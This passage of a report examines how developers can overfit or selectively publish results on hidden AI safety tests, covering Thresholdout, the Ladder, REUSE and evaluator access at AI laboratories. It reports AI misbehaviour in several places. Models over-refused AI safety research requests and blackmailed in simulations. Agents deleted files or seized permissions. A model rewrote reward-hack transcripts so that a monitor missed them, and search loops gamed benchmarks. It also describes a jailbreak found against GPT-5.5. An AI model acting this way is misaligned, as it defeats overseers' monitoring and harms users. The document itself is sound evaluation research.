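4. If the gap is smaller, the custodian returns the rate on the developer's own prompts. The developer already knew that number, so it learns only that the hidden prompts roughly agree.
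5. If the gap is larger, the custodian returns the hidden failure rate with fresh noise added, takes one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget runs out, the custodian stops answering.

Suppose a model fails on 0.6% of the developer's prompts and 0.8% of the hidden ones. The custodian will most likely return 0.6% and leave the budget unchanged. If the developer has trained a model on its own prompts until the model fails on none of them, but the model fails on 3% of the hidden prompts, the custodian will probably return 3% with random noise added and reduce the budget.

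The budget therefore limits how many times the developer's own data can disagree with the hidden set, not how many queries the developer can make. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. A developer with good tests of its own could keep making queries for a long time.

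### Why noise limits overfitting

The noise gives Thresholdout a property called differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one item, and any set O of possible answers,

Pr[answer from S is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from S′ is in O]

With ε = 0.1, replacing one prompt can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%. A looser version of the definition adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side.

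A model overfits a test when it depends on the particular items in that test. The developer who trained a model to refuse six failed requests could do so because the transcripts identified them. If replacing any one test prompt would barely change the probability of the answers a developer receives, those answers can't point the developer to particular prompts. They can still show that the model fails too often, because the failure rate is a property of the whole set.

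Differential privacy suits adaptive queries for two reasons. Nothing the developer does with the answers can weaken the protection, so the custodian needs no assumptions about how the developer builds the next model. The privacy losses also add up predictably. Five answers that are each ε-differentially private are together 5ε-differentially private, even if each query depends on earlier answers.

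Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, turn this into a limit on error. If a developer chooses a model using only ε-differentially private answers from n hidden items, then

Pr[measured and true failure rates differ by more than ε] ≤ 6e^(−ε²n)

With 10,000 items and ε = 0.03, the chance of an error above three percentage points is at most 0.07%. With 500 items, the bound is 3.8, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

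### An experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues used artificial data to demonstrate the danger of ordinary holdout reuse. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. The numbers had no relation to the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

A simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to correlate with the label in the training set. The analyst checked each one against the holdout set, discarded those whose correlation was too weak or had the opposite sign there, and combined up to 500 of the strongest into a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, averaged over 100 runs. Each check revealed only a little about the holdout set, but the final classifier combined the results of hundreds of checks.

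When the same analyst used Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. It could be off by up to four percentage points because the researchers had set the threshold at 4%. In a second experiment, they made 20 of the variables weakly predictive. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so blocking false patterns had not hidden the real ones.

The experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't test the theorem because it used a lower threshold than the proof required and a different kind of noise. Its holdout set was also 20 times the size of the 500-prompt test, and an error of four points matters less when accuracy is near 50%. With the same threshold on the safety test, the method would usually report a 0% failure rate for a model that failed on none of the developer's prompts and 3% of the hidden ones.

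### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions need only an accurate record of the best model so far, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to provide only that. The organiser sets a step size, such as one percentage point, and compares each new model's error rate with the best one released so far. If the new rate is lower by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and releases it. Otherwise the contestant sees the previous best error rate again.

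The step size limits how much the contestant can learn. With a step of one percentage point, the reported error rate can fall at most 100 times, however many models the contestant submits, and every other answer repeats a number the contestant already has. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n items, the error in the reported best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows only slowly with k because k appears inside a logarithm, whereas releasing every score can produce an error on the order of √(k/n).

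The researchers tested the Ladder with an attack that needs no skill at prediction. The attacker submits random guesses for all the labels, keeps the guesses that score better than chance and submits their majority vote. Each retained guess agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The researchers simulated the attack with 4,000 labels for the public ranking and 8,000 separate labels for checking accuracy. Under Kaggle's usual rule, the attacker's public score soon became far better than its accuracy on the separate labels, which stayed near 50%. Under the Ladder, this gap was small because each new record made the next one harder to set by luck.

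The version of the Ladder in that test sets its step size from the variation between the new model's results and the previous best's. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The only changes in the top ten were among places five to eight, where the differences between submissions were not statistically significant, so the Ladder would have made little difference to an honest contestant.

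### How the number of queries affects test size

The methods differ most in how quickly the test set must grow with the number of queries, m. The table gives the approximate growth needed to keep every answer equally accurate.

| Method | Growth in test items |
|---|---|
| All queries fixed in advance, exact scores | log m |
| Adaptive queries, new items for each one | m |
| Adaptive queries, exact scores on the same items | m |
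| Adaptive queries, noise added to every score | √m |
| Adaptive queries, a very slow algorithm | a power of log m |
| Thresholdout | log m, multiplied by a factor that depends on the budget for disagreements |

Adding noise to every score is simple and much better than returning exact scores, since 100 times as many queries need only about ten times as many items. The slow algorithm would do better still, but its running time grows with the number of possible items, which for a safety test means every possible prompt.

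No practical method can avoid this trade-off completely. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and separately Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that any algorithm that accurately answers more than about n² adaptive queries on n items must be impractically slow, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. Their proofs use an adversary who knows the true population and can ask any query. Thresholdout avoids this limit by giving new information only when the two datasets disagree, and the Ladder does so by not estimating every model's score.

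For 500 prompts, n² is 250,000, far more queries than the custodian of a small safety test would need to allow. The test would become unreliable long before it had answered that many.

### The noise on a 500-prompt test

Google Research summarised the 2015 theory by saying that the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size. That describes a rate of growth, and the constants matter for a small test. Under the main theorem for Thresholdout, the number of hidden items must be at least about

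1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

when the budget B is small. Here m is the number of queries, β is the permitted chance of any wrong answer and τ is the largest acceptable error. In the running example, the pass mark is 1.2 percentage points below the limit, so an error larger than that could turn a fail into a pass. For five queries, one disagreement and a 5% chance of error, the formula requires about 64 million prompts.

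Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and a narrower calculation is more favorable to the method. Suppose the first model fails, and the custodian returns its number of failures with noise added. The custodian will pass the second model only if it has no failures, and wants the chance of a false clearance to be at most 1%. Under a sharper bound in the same 2015 paper, the noise must then average about 12 failures in either direction.

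That allows a second query, which the simple count of possible answers did not allow when the custodian returned exact scores. But the returned number is almost useless, because a model at the 2% limit averages ten failures and the custodian might report 25 for it, or a negative number.

Rare failures make the problem worse. The required noise depends on how much one prompt can change the count, which is one failure no matter how rare failures are. Ordinary sampling variation does shrink, from about 11 failures for a model that fails on half of the 500 prompts to about three for a model that fails on 2%. Noise of 12 failures would therefore be tolerable on a benchmark where models get half the answers wrong, but on a safety test where a model fails on 2% of prompts, it would exceed the 10 failures being counted. A larger test helps slowly, because the noise in percentage points shrinks with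 the square root of the number of prompts, from 2.4 points with 500 prompts to about 0.24 points with 50,000.

A one-bit version of the Ladder, which Bertran and colleagues used with their AI agents, suits the 500-prompt test better. Suppose the custodian allows five queries, adds "improved" or "not improved" to each "fail" and retires the prompts after the first pass. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the developer could submit at most 16 different models across all possible sequences of answers. A pass mark of two failures then keeps the total chance of a false clearance below 4.2%.

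If the test returned only "fail", the pass mark could be three. The extra bit requires a stricter mark, which lowers the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes any one query from about 76% to 54%. Whether the extra bit is worth this reduction depends on the developer's own tests. If they already show which changes help, it adds little.

The one-bit method also gives weak estimates of the failure rate itself. With 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 items, Bertran and colleagues' basic bound allows an error of 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Their tighter bound for classification at best roughly halves these errors. Even if it halved them all, the errors allowed at the last three improvements would still exceed 2 percentage points, the gap between a perfect model and the 2% limit.

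### When a test returns several scores

Many safety tests report a separate score for each type of harm, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting several scores can undo the Ladder's protection. Each record on a single score makes the next one harder to set, but when there are several scores, a model that loses overall can still be the best for someone who cares mainly about fraud. Many more submissions therefore count as records and reveal information about the test set.

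For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is proportional to log k and users can weight them however they like, the required size grows with √k, the same rate as for adaptive queries in general. The √k rate holds even if the organiser reveals only which model is approximately the best under the chosen weights.

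Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on real data, using stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their simulated attacker built thousands of routers, each of which randomly assigned every prompt to one of two existing models. The attacker kept the routers with promising results and combined them by majority vote. The final router was a false winner if it ranked first on the reused part of the data but not on a separate part that the attacker never queried.

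The attack produced a false winner in an average of 95% of trials when the organiser released a router's scores on every criterion unless an earlier submission had beaten it on all of them. The average was 49% when the organiser released only new records on a single combined score. The final router never ranked first on the separate data. Requiring a clear margin of improvement reduced false winners. On one benchmark, a margin of half a percentage point cut their rate from 93% to 67% under the first rule and from 56% to 8% under the second.

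The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, so they are no threat to a custodian who allows only five submissions. They matter more for a company's internal test, which automated agents might query thousands of times. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development would run into the problem. A custodian can avoid most of the problem by returning one overall result, but then the developer isn't told which kind of harm to work on.

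### Whether reuse misleads in practice

Worst-case theory has been a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested existing image classifiers on newly collected images. Allouah and Duchi summarise the result: absolute accuracy shifted, but the models' relative progress largely remained. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in their photo competition, as did Roelofs and colleagues in their larger study of Kaggle.

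Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder without meaning to. Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful machine learning strategies are simple. They had one AI agent develop a model using validation scores and another summarise its strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from the summary and the training data alone, and largely matched the original's performance. A summary that short can't carry much information about individual validation items.

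When the researchers did the same with models that agents had deliberately overfitted to the validation data, the gains disappeared. This check caught every overfitted model and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. A custodian could use a similar check to audit a safety repair, but it would be weaker on a test for rare failures. Refusing six particular requests could be enough to pass such a test, and an instruction to refuse them might fit into 32 tokens.

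The older studies are somewhat reassuring about safety tests. Developers usually improve safety with general methods, such as better training data, which should also work on new prompts. A custodian who returns only scores also gives developers no more information than Kaggle gives its contestants.

But a safety test needs an accurate failure rate, and the ImageNet study found that rankings were more stable than absolute scores. Some of the shift in scores may have come from harder images, and a custodian comparing old and new prompts would also have to consider whether they differ in difficulty. ImageNet also has 50,000 test images, so changing six answers barely affects a score, but the same change decides the result of the 500-prompt test.

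The older evidence also comes mainly from people. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that language-model search loops can exploit a reused benchmark without being told to cheat. In its experiments, the loops write programs, and the failure appears in the code.

### Private variants and selective disclosure

A test can mislead the public even if no model overfits it. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published by Shivalika Singh and colleagues in 2025, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest. Large companies' models also appeared in more comparisons and stayed on the site longer than open models, which further distorted the ranking.

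Chatbot Arena constantly receives new prompts from its users, so a developer can't simply memorise a fixed set, but choosing the highest score from many models still overstates how good the chosen model is. If 27 equally good models receive independent scores, the highest will on average be about two standard errors above the truth. If 27 models at the 2% limit took the 500-prompt test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is up to about 54%.

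This evidence transfers to safety tests more directly than the evidence on overfitting, because selective publication requires only that a developer can query privately and choose what to publish. Developers have commercial reasons to do this for a safety pass as well as for a high ranking. Adding noise to the scores would not help if the developer could still hide 26 of them. But a safety custodian can prevent this more easily than an open website can. The custodian runs every query, so it can include all of them in the error calculation and publish how many there were.

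### Query limits for AI agents

Recent work has begun to limit queries in automated AI development. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve their own programs for solving equations, allows at most 90 validation submissions across three groups of tasks. A submission counts toward the limit as soon as its evaluation begins. An independent evaluator scores the finished programs on hidden cases, and the running agent never receives those scores.

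Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, go further and control the chance of error across the whole search. In their method, REUSE, an agent proposes up to K changes to a system in each round and hears only which change, if any, the evaluator has accepted. The evaluator divides the total alpha among all the histories that could have led to the current round. If p changes have been accepted before round t, each comparison receives

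α × w(t) × v(p) / [C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds in which the evaluator accepted a change, and K^p is the number of ways to choose which change it accepted in each of those rounds. The last factor of K counts the current proposals. The weights w(t) = 1/[t(t+1)] and v(p) = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] each sum to 1, so the total never exceeds α. As in alpha spending, the rule is fixed before the first result arrives.

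The researchers tested REUSE on predicting forest types. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the evaluator used the same test examples throughout. The researchers measured the true effect of each accepted change on a separate set of 50,000 examples. The table gives results from 30 runs with 2,000 test examples.

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted changes per run | False improvements in all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
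|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if better than the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Equal division of alpha among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE achieved almost the same gain as the loosest rule, with no false improvements. It outperformed equal division partly because it spends more alpha early, when large improvements are easiest to find. In the first round, it allots each comparison an alpha of about 0.16%, against 0.003% under equal division. With 10,000 test examples, equal division gained 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

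Equal division made no false improvements either, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. The case for counting them rests on the proof, which covers agents that exploit feedback better than the small model in the experiment.

REUSE would need changes before it could clear a model as safe. It tests whether each version is better than the last, so a series of real improvements can still end above the 2% limit. REUSE also needs more data than the 500-prompt test has. With one proposal per round, a total alpha of 5% and half of each allowance reserved for estimating the size of the gain, the first accepted change would have to fix at least eight failures without causing any new ones. A change that cut the true failure rate from 2% to 0.5% would do so only about half the time.

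### What to publish and what to hide

When a custodian hides the prompts and most of the results, the public has to trust a test that no outsider can inspect. Truong and colleagues propose separating a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the prompts, the answer key and the rules for scoring and combining the answers. The design is a statement of what the test measures, with evidence that it does measure this. They argue for keeping the content private and making the design public, and compare five existing tests with that standard.

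| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Active questions confidential | Detailed specifications and validity studies published |
| US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Test images kept from vendors | Protocols and detailed results published |
| SEAL, Scale AI's language-model tests | Private | General methods published, specifics hidden |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users, but a public scoring formula | Largely open |
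| HELM, Stanford's language-model tests | Almost entirely public | Public |

The case for hiding content draws on economic models of incentives. In one, an employer can make workers spread their effort more evenly by keeping secret exactly how much each measure of performance counts. By analogy, a developer who doesn't know which harms count most has to reduce all of them. Truong and colleagues also report models in which secrecy fails, for example because several developers pool their results and work out the hidden rule. They offer no formal model of their own, and the value of secrecy depends on whether a developer who knows the rule would game the test or make real improvements.

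A safety custodian has good reason to publish the passing threshold, although their division puts it among the things to hide. The false-clearance bound holds even if the developer knows the threshold, because it doesn't reveal which prompts the custodian drew. Publishing it in advance also stops the custodian from moving it after seeing a result. The custodian does have reason to hide the detailed scoring rule. If a developer knew that an automatic grader treats any answer beginning with an apology as a refusal, it could train the model to apologise and then comply. An outside reviewer could check the rule without publishing it.

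A developer can log the prompts whenever the test runs through its interface, so Truong and colleagues also recommend replacing hidden items regularly, as the SAT does. The Ladder and Thresholdout make each set of prompts last longer, but they can't protect prompts the developer has logged.

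## Who can see and query safety tests at AI laboratories today

A custodian can limit feedback only if it controls the test. In a clinical trial, the sponsor pays for the study but the monitoring committee holds the interim results. At AI laboratories in 2026, the developer often writes the safety test, runs it, reads every result and decides what to do next. Outside evaluators take over some of these jobs, which vary by agreement.

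METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, writes its own software tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of the hardest on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the harmful hacking requests and the institute found a single attack pattern that made the model comply with them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes a plan in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to review the alignment tests that OpenAI wrote for itself, which look for tendencies such as deception and manipulation.

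| Test | Who writes it | Who runs it | Who can see the items | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's alignment audits | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR's tasks, run through an API | METR | METR, on the developer's servers | METR, and the developer if it logs them | METR, and the developer if METR shares them |
| UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards | OpenAI (requests) and UK AISI (attack) | UK AISI | Both | Both |
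| Transluce's review | OpenAI, with some tests from Transluce | Each runs its own | Both, for the tests OpenAI selects | Both, and a committee of OpenAI's board |

In all four cases, the developer decides whether to change the model or release it.

### Anthropic's three-way split

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company tries to stop its safety tests from shaping the models they judge. Anthropic compares its method to the usual split into training, validation and test data:

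1. An "outer layer" serves as the test set. It consists of audits of the model's behaviour and monitoring during training and real use. Staff do not train the model against it or try out fixes on it.
2. When the outer layer reveals a problem, staff build a simple, fixed test that recreates it. This is the validation set, and they can run it on one attempted fix after another.
3. The training data for the fix come from a separate source, unlike either of the other two.

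Suppose monitoring shows that a coding agent sometimes deletes other people's files when it tidies up. Staff might write 50 file-tidying tasks as a validation set, then train the model on quite different tasks where it could overstep its authority. Once the model behaves well on the 50 tasks, the outer layer can show whether the problem is really gone.

A pass on the validation set can't show that a fix lowered the true failure rate. In the 500-prompt example, suppose a developer thinks a fix is equally likely to have cut the rate to 0.5% or to have patched only the prompts that failed, leaving the rate at about 2%. On the same 500 prompts, the model is certain to pass if only the failed prompts were patched, and has about an 89% chance of passing if the rate fell to 0.5%. A pass therefore lowers the developer's confidence that the rate fell, from 50% to 47%. A pass on 500 new prompts would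 raise it to 97%.

Unlike a fixed dataset, Anthropic's outer layer can supply new evidence because real use brings new conversations and auditors can ask new questions. Where Anthropic's alignment tests use public datasets, the company keeps those datasets out of training with canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that let developers find and remove copies of a file. It also reports that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training.

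The outer layer can still affect training at Anthropic, because staff act on what they find there. Their main safeguard is to look for the cause of a failure before they fix it. For a simple fault, such as refusing harmless requests, they may simply add examples of the right behaviour. They treat subtler failures more cautiously. When a model refused too many requests about AI safety research, staff traced the refusals to an imbalance in other training data, which had made the model respond cautiously to certain styles of writing. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Staff took several months to fix models that resorted to blackmail in simulated office work, and they used data very unlike the test.

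The company has also left some known problems unfixed, including whistleblowing by the model, because it had not analyzed them enough to fix them properly. This is modest evidence that staff follow the rule, since a narrow patch would have made the results look better.

After seeing worrying behaviour during early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff added training tasks that penalised actions such as gaining permissions the model should not have and destroying data during a clean-up. They built the tasks without trying them against any evaluation and deliberately made them unlike the evaluations. The tasks also did not imitate the complex internal work in which the most worrying behaviour had appeared, so Anthropic attributes any later improvement there to generalisation.

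This split is stricter than the practice of the developer in the 500-prompt example, but it separates only datasets, whereas a trial also separates people. A trial statistician who has seen the interim results should not help redesign the trial. In its account of the split, Anthropic mentions no similar rule for staff who read audit results, and finding a root cause may require the same people to read the failures and design the fix. Anthropic also does not say there how many times staff ran the outer layer on each model.

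Written rules can also fail by accident. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic tries to keep the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, hidden from this program. Otherwise, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, making it weaker evidence of what the model is doing. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the scoring program in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. The company judged the overall risk from its process errors to be small for this model but considered the same standard of care insufficient for more capable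 ones.

Anthropic also measured how well one of its training monitors withstood repeated feedback. The monitor looks for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task. Staff took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look more innocent. With one attempt at each, the model lowered the detection rate by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged all of them often enough to count as a severe issue. When staff allowed up to ten rounds of five rewrites and let the model read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severe level.

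The experiment gave the model both more attempts and more information, so it can't show which mattered more. Anthropic calls the second setting unrealistically adversarial because the company does not train models against this monitor. But the agent needed only 50 attempts, so the result is still a warning about safety tests that return explanations to an AI agent.

### Testing checkpoints until one passes

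The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a related objection in 2025, arguing that a pass is weaker evidence of safety if a company tests many snapshots (checkpoints) of a model until one passes. This is the selection problem from the 500-prompt example. With 20 checkpoints at the 2% limit and independent results, the chance of at least one undeserved pass would be about 43%.

The strength of the objection depends on how the developer chooses which model to release. If it commits in advance to releasing the final checkpoint and changes nothing in response to earlier results, it can test 19 earlier checkpoints without raising the final one's 2.8% chance of an undeserved pass. Early tests are also useful because they can show when a problem appeared and leave time to fix it. They weaken the final result only if the developer uses them to decide which checkpoint to release or how to train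 the next one.

Anthropic's search for root causes reduces the danger that a fix will work only on the test, but it does not address selection among checkpoints. To judge the effect of selection, an outsider would need to know how many checkpoints the company tested, what it changed between them and why it stopped. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

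A developer can also run too few tests. After UK AISI found an attack on GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that outside testers it had hired confirmed the repair. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The independent evidence therefore concerned a version that OpenAI had already replaced. A custodian who limits queries must reserve one for the version that will be released.

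### Tests that run on the developer's servers

Truong and colleagues raised the risk that a developer could log prompts sent to its API. Encrypting the prompts in transit doesn't prevent this, because the server has to decrypt them before the model can process them. Prompts about weapons or hacking are especially exposed because developers monitor for such requests.

Losing test items matters because good ones are scarce. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its 38 tasks and concluded that it would need more hard ones. Even if the model had failed all 38, and they were a random sample of the tasks that matter, its true success rate could have been as high as 7.6% at the 95% confidence level. If some of the tasks had leaked, METR would have had even fewer for the next model.

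The simplest protection is the developer's promise not to store the prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "zero-data retention where needed" among the things the company gave outside evaluators of GPT-5. This prevents logged prompts from ending up in training data by mistake. But the evaluator has to trust the company to keep its promise, and the company can still read the prompts while the server processes them.

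Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets poorly. They discuss two technical ways to achieve what they call "mutual privacy", which would allow a model to be tested without the evaluator revealing the test or the developer revealing the model.

The hardware route uses a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its memory hidden even from the owner of the machine. It works roughly as follows:

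1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the model on the prompts and releases only certain results.
2. The processor produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends the model's weights to the enclave in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the prompts in the same way.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the agreed results.

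The cryptographic route computes on the prompts while they stay encrypted, so neither side has to trust the maker of the processor. But the calculations are far too slow for a large model. The hardware route is more practical at present; Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, described earlier, used secure computing environments.

With either route, the developer gets the prompts anyway if the agreed program returns full transcripts.

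### When the developer pays for the test

A developer may also have access to a test because it paid for the test's creation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the test. Some of the mathematicians had not known about the funding.

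In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions in the FrontierMath benchmark, and that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI said it was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it measured about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a smaller set of problems, probably with more computing power. The difference in scores doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. But because OpenAI had access to the solutions, outsiders had to consider training as a possible explanation.

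A separate set of problems can settle such a question, but a set of 50 can reveal only a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 25% both on those 50 problems and on 250 others whose solutions the developer has seen, its scores on the two sets would differ by chance alone, and 95% of the time the difference would be within about 13 percentage points. A model that had memorised one in twenty of the exposed solutions would therefore probably go unnoticed.

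FrontierMath measures an ability that developers want to advertise. But on a test of dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, a model that had memorised the solutions would look more dangerous than it was. A developer who wanted its model cleared would instead have to use its access to train the model to refuse or fail those particular tasks. It would need only the questions to do this, so the custodian of a safety test has to hide the questions as well as the solutions.

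### Who controls publication

Secrecy at AI laboratories mostly keeps information from the public while the developer sees everything, whereas secrecy in a clinical trial keeps interim results from the sponsor. OpenAI requires outside evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. In one, the company's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval to publish.

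The excerpt also allows for contracts in which OpenAI owns the evaluator's work and licenses it back for research. If that work included new test items, OpenAI would own part of the test, as it did with FrontierMath.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result. The sponsor of a clinical trial also pays its monitoring committee, so payment alone does not make OpenAI's arrangement weaker than a trial's.

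For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version of the model without its usual restrictions, access to its raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. Readers can't tell what METR would have written without that review, but they can take it into account because METR disclosed it.

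Companies differ in how much information they share. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. Google thus allowed outside review of its internal use of AI, and Google DeepMind ran the double-blind pilot. METR's pilot let evaluators learn about the company, while the double-blind pilot kept the company from learning about the evaluators' prompts.

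### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with about the same access as employees. The arrangement was so new that no standards existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR publishes its own results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

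Three weeks later, METR used that freedom to disagree with part of Anthropic's August assessment of the danger that AI could speed up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

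Anthropic could still withhold evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore read METR's judgement but can't check most of the reasons for it. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

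**Four evaluators at OpenAI.** On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for a team of six. The table compares the terms of the agreements. For every evaluator except Transluce, it uses the fuller account in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

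| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and records of changes to training | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Its terms for this assessment are less detailed than Apollo's |
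| Transluce, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests, a large number of old transcripts and a handful of models | One public report, with a complete version for a board committee |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The models' internals | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

This is less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

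The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its work. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings. Like a trial's monitoring committee, it will see results that the public can't, but here the developer sees them too.

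Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose OpenAI built five candidate models, four failed its alignment tests, and it released the fifth, which passed. Transluce could report the pass but not the four failures, even if it had tested those models, so the public would lack the history needed to interpret the pass. The board committee would see the whole history, but only for the few models Transluce can access.

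Embedded evaluators cannot easily act as custodians too, because they explain the problems they find to people who can fix them, and the developer learns a great deal from each problem they report. METR can run one search after another on checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run, which should help it find failures that a fixed test would miss. But once METR describes a failure to OpenAI, the prompts that revealed it are no longer hidden, and METR would need new ones to clear the repaired model.

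### The dismissals at OpenAI

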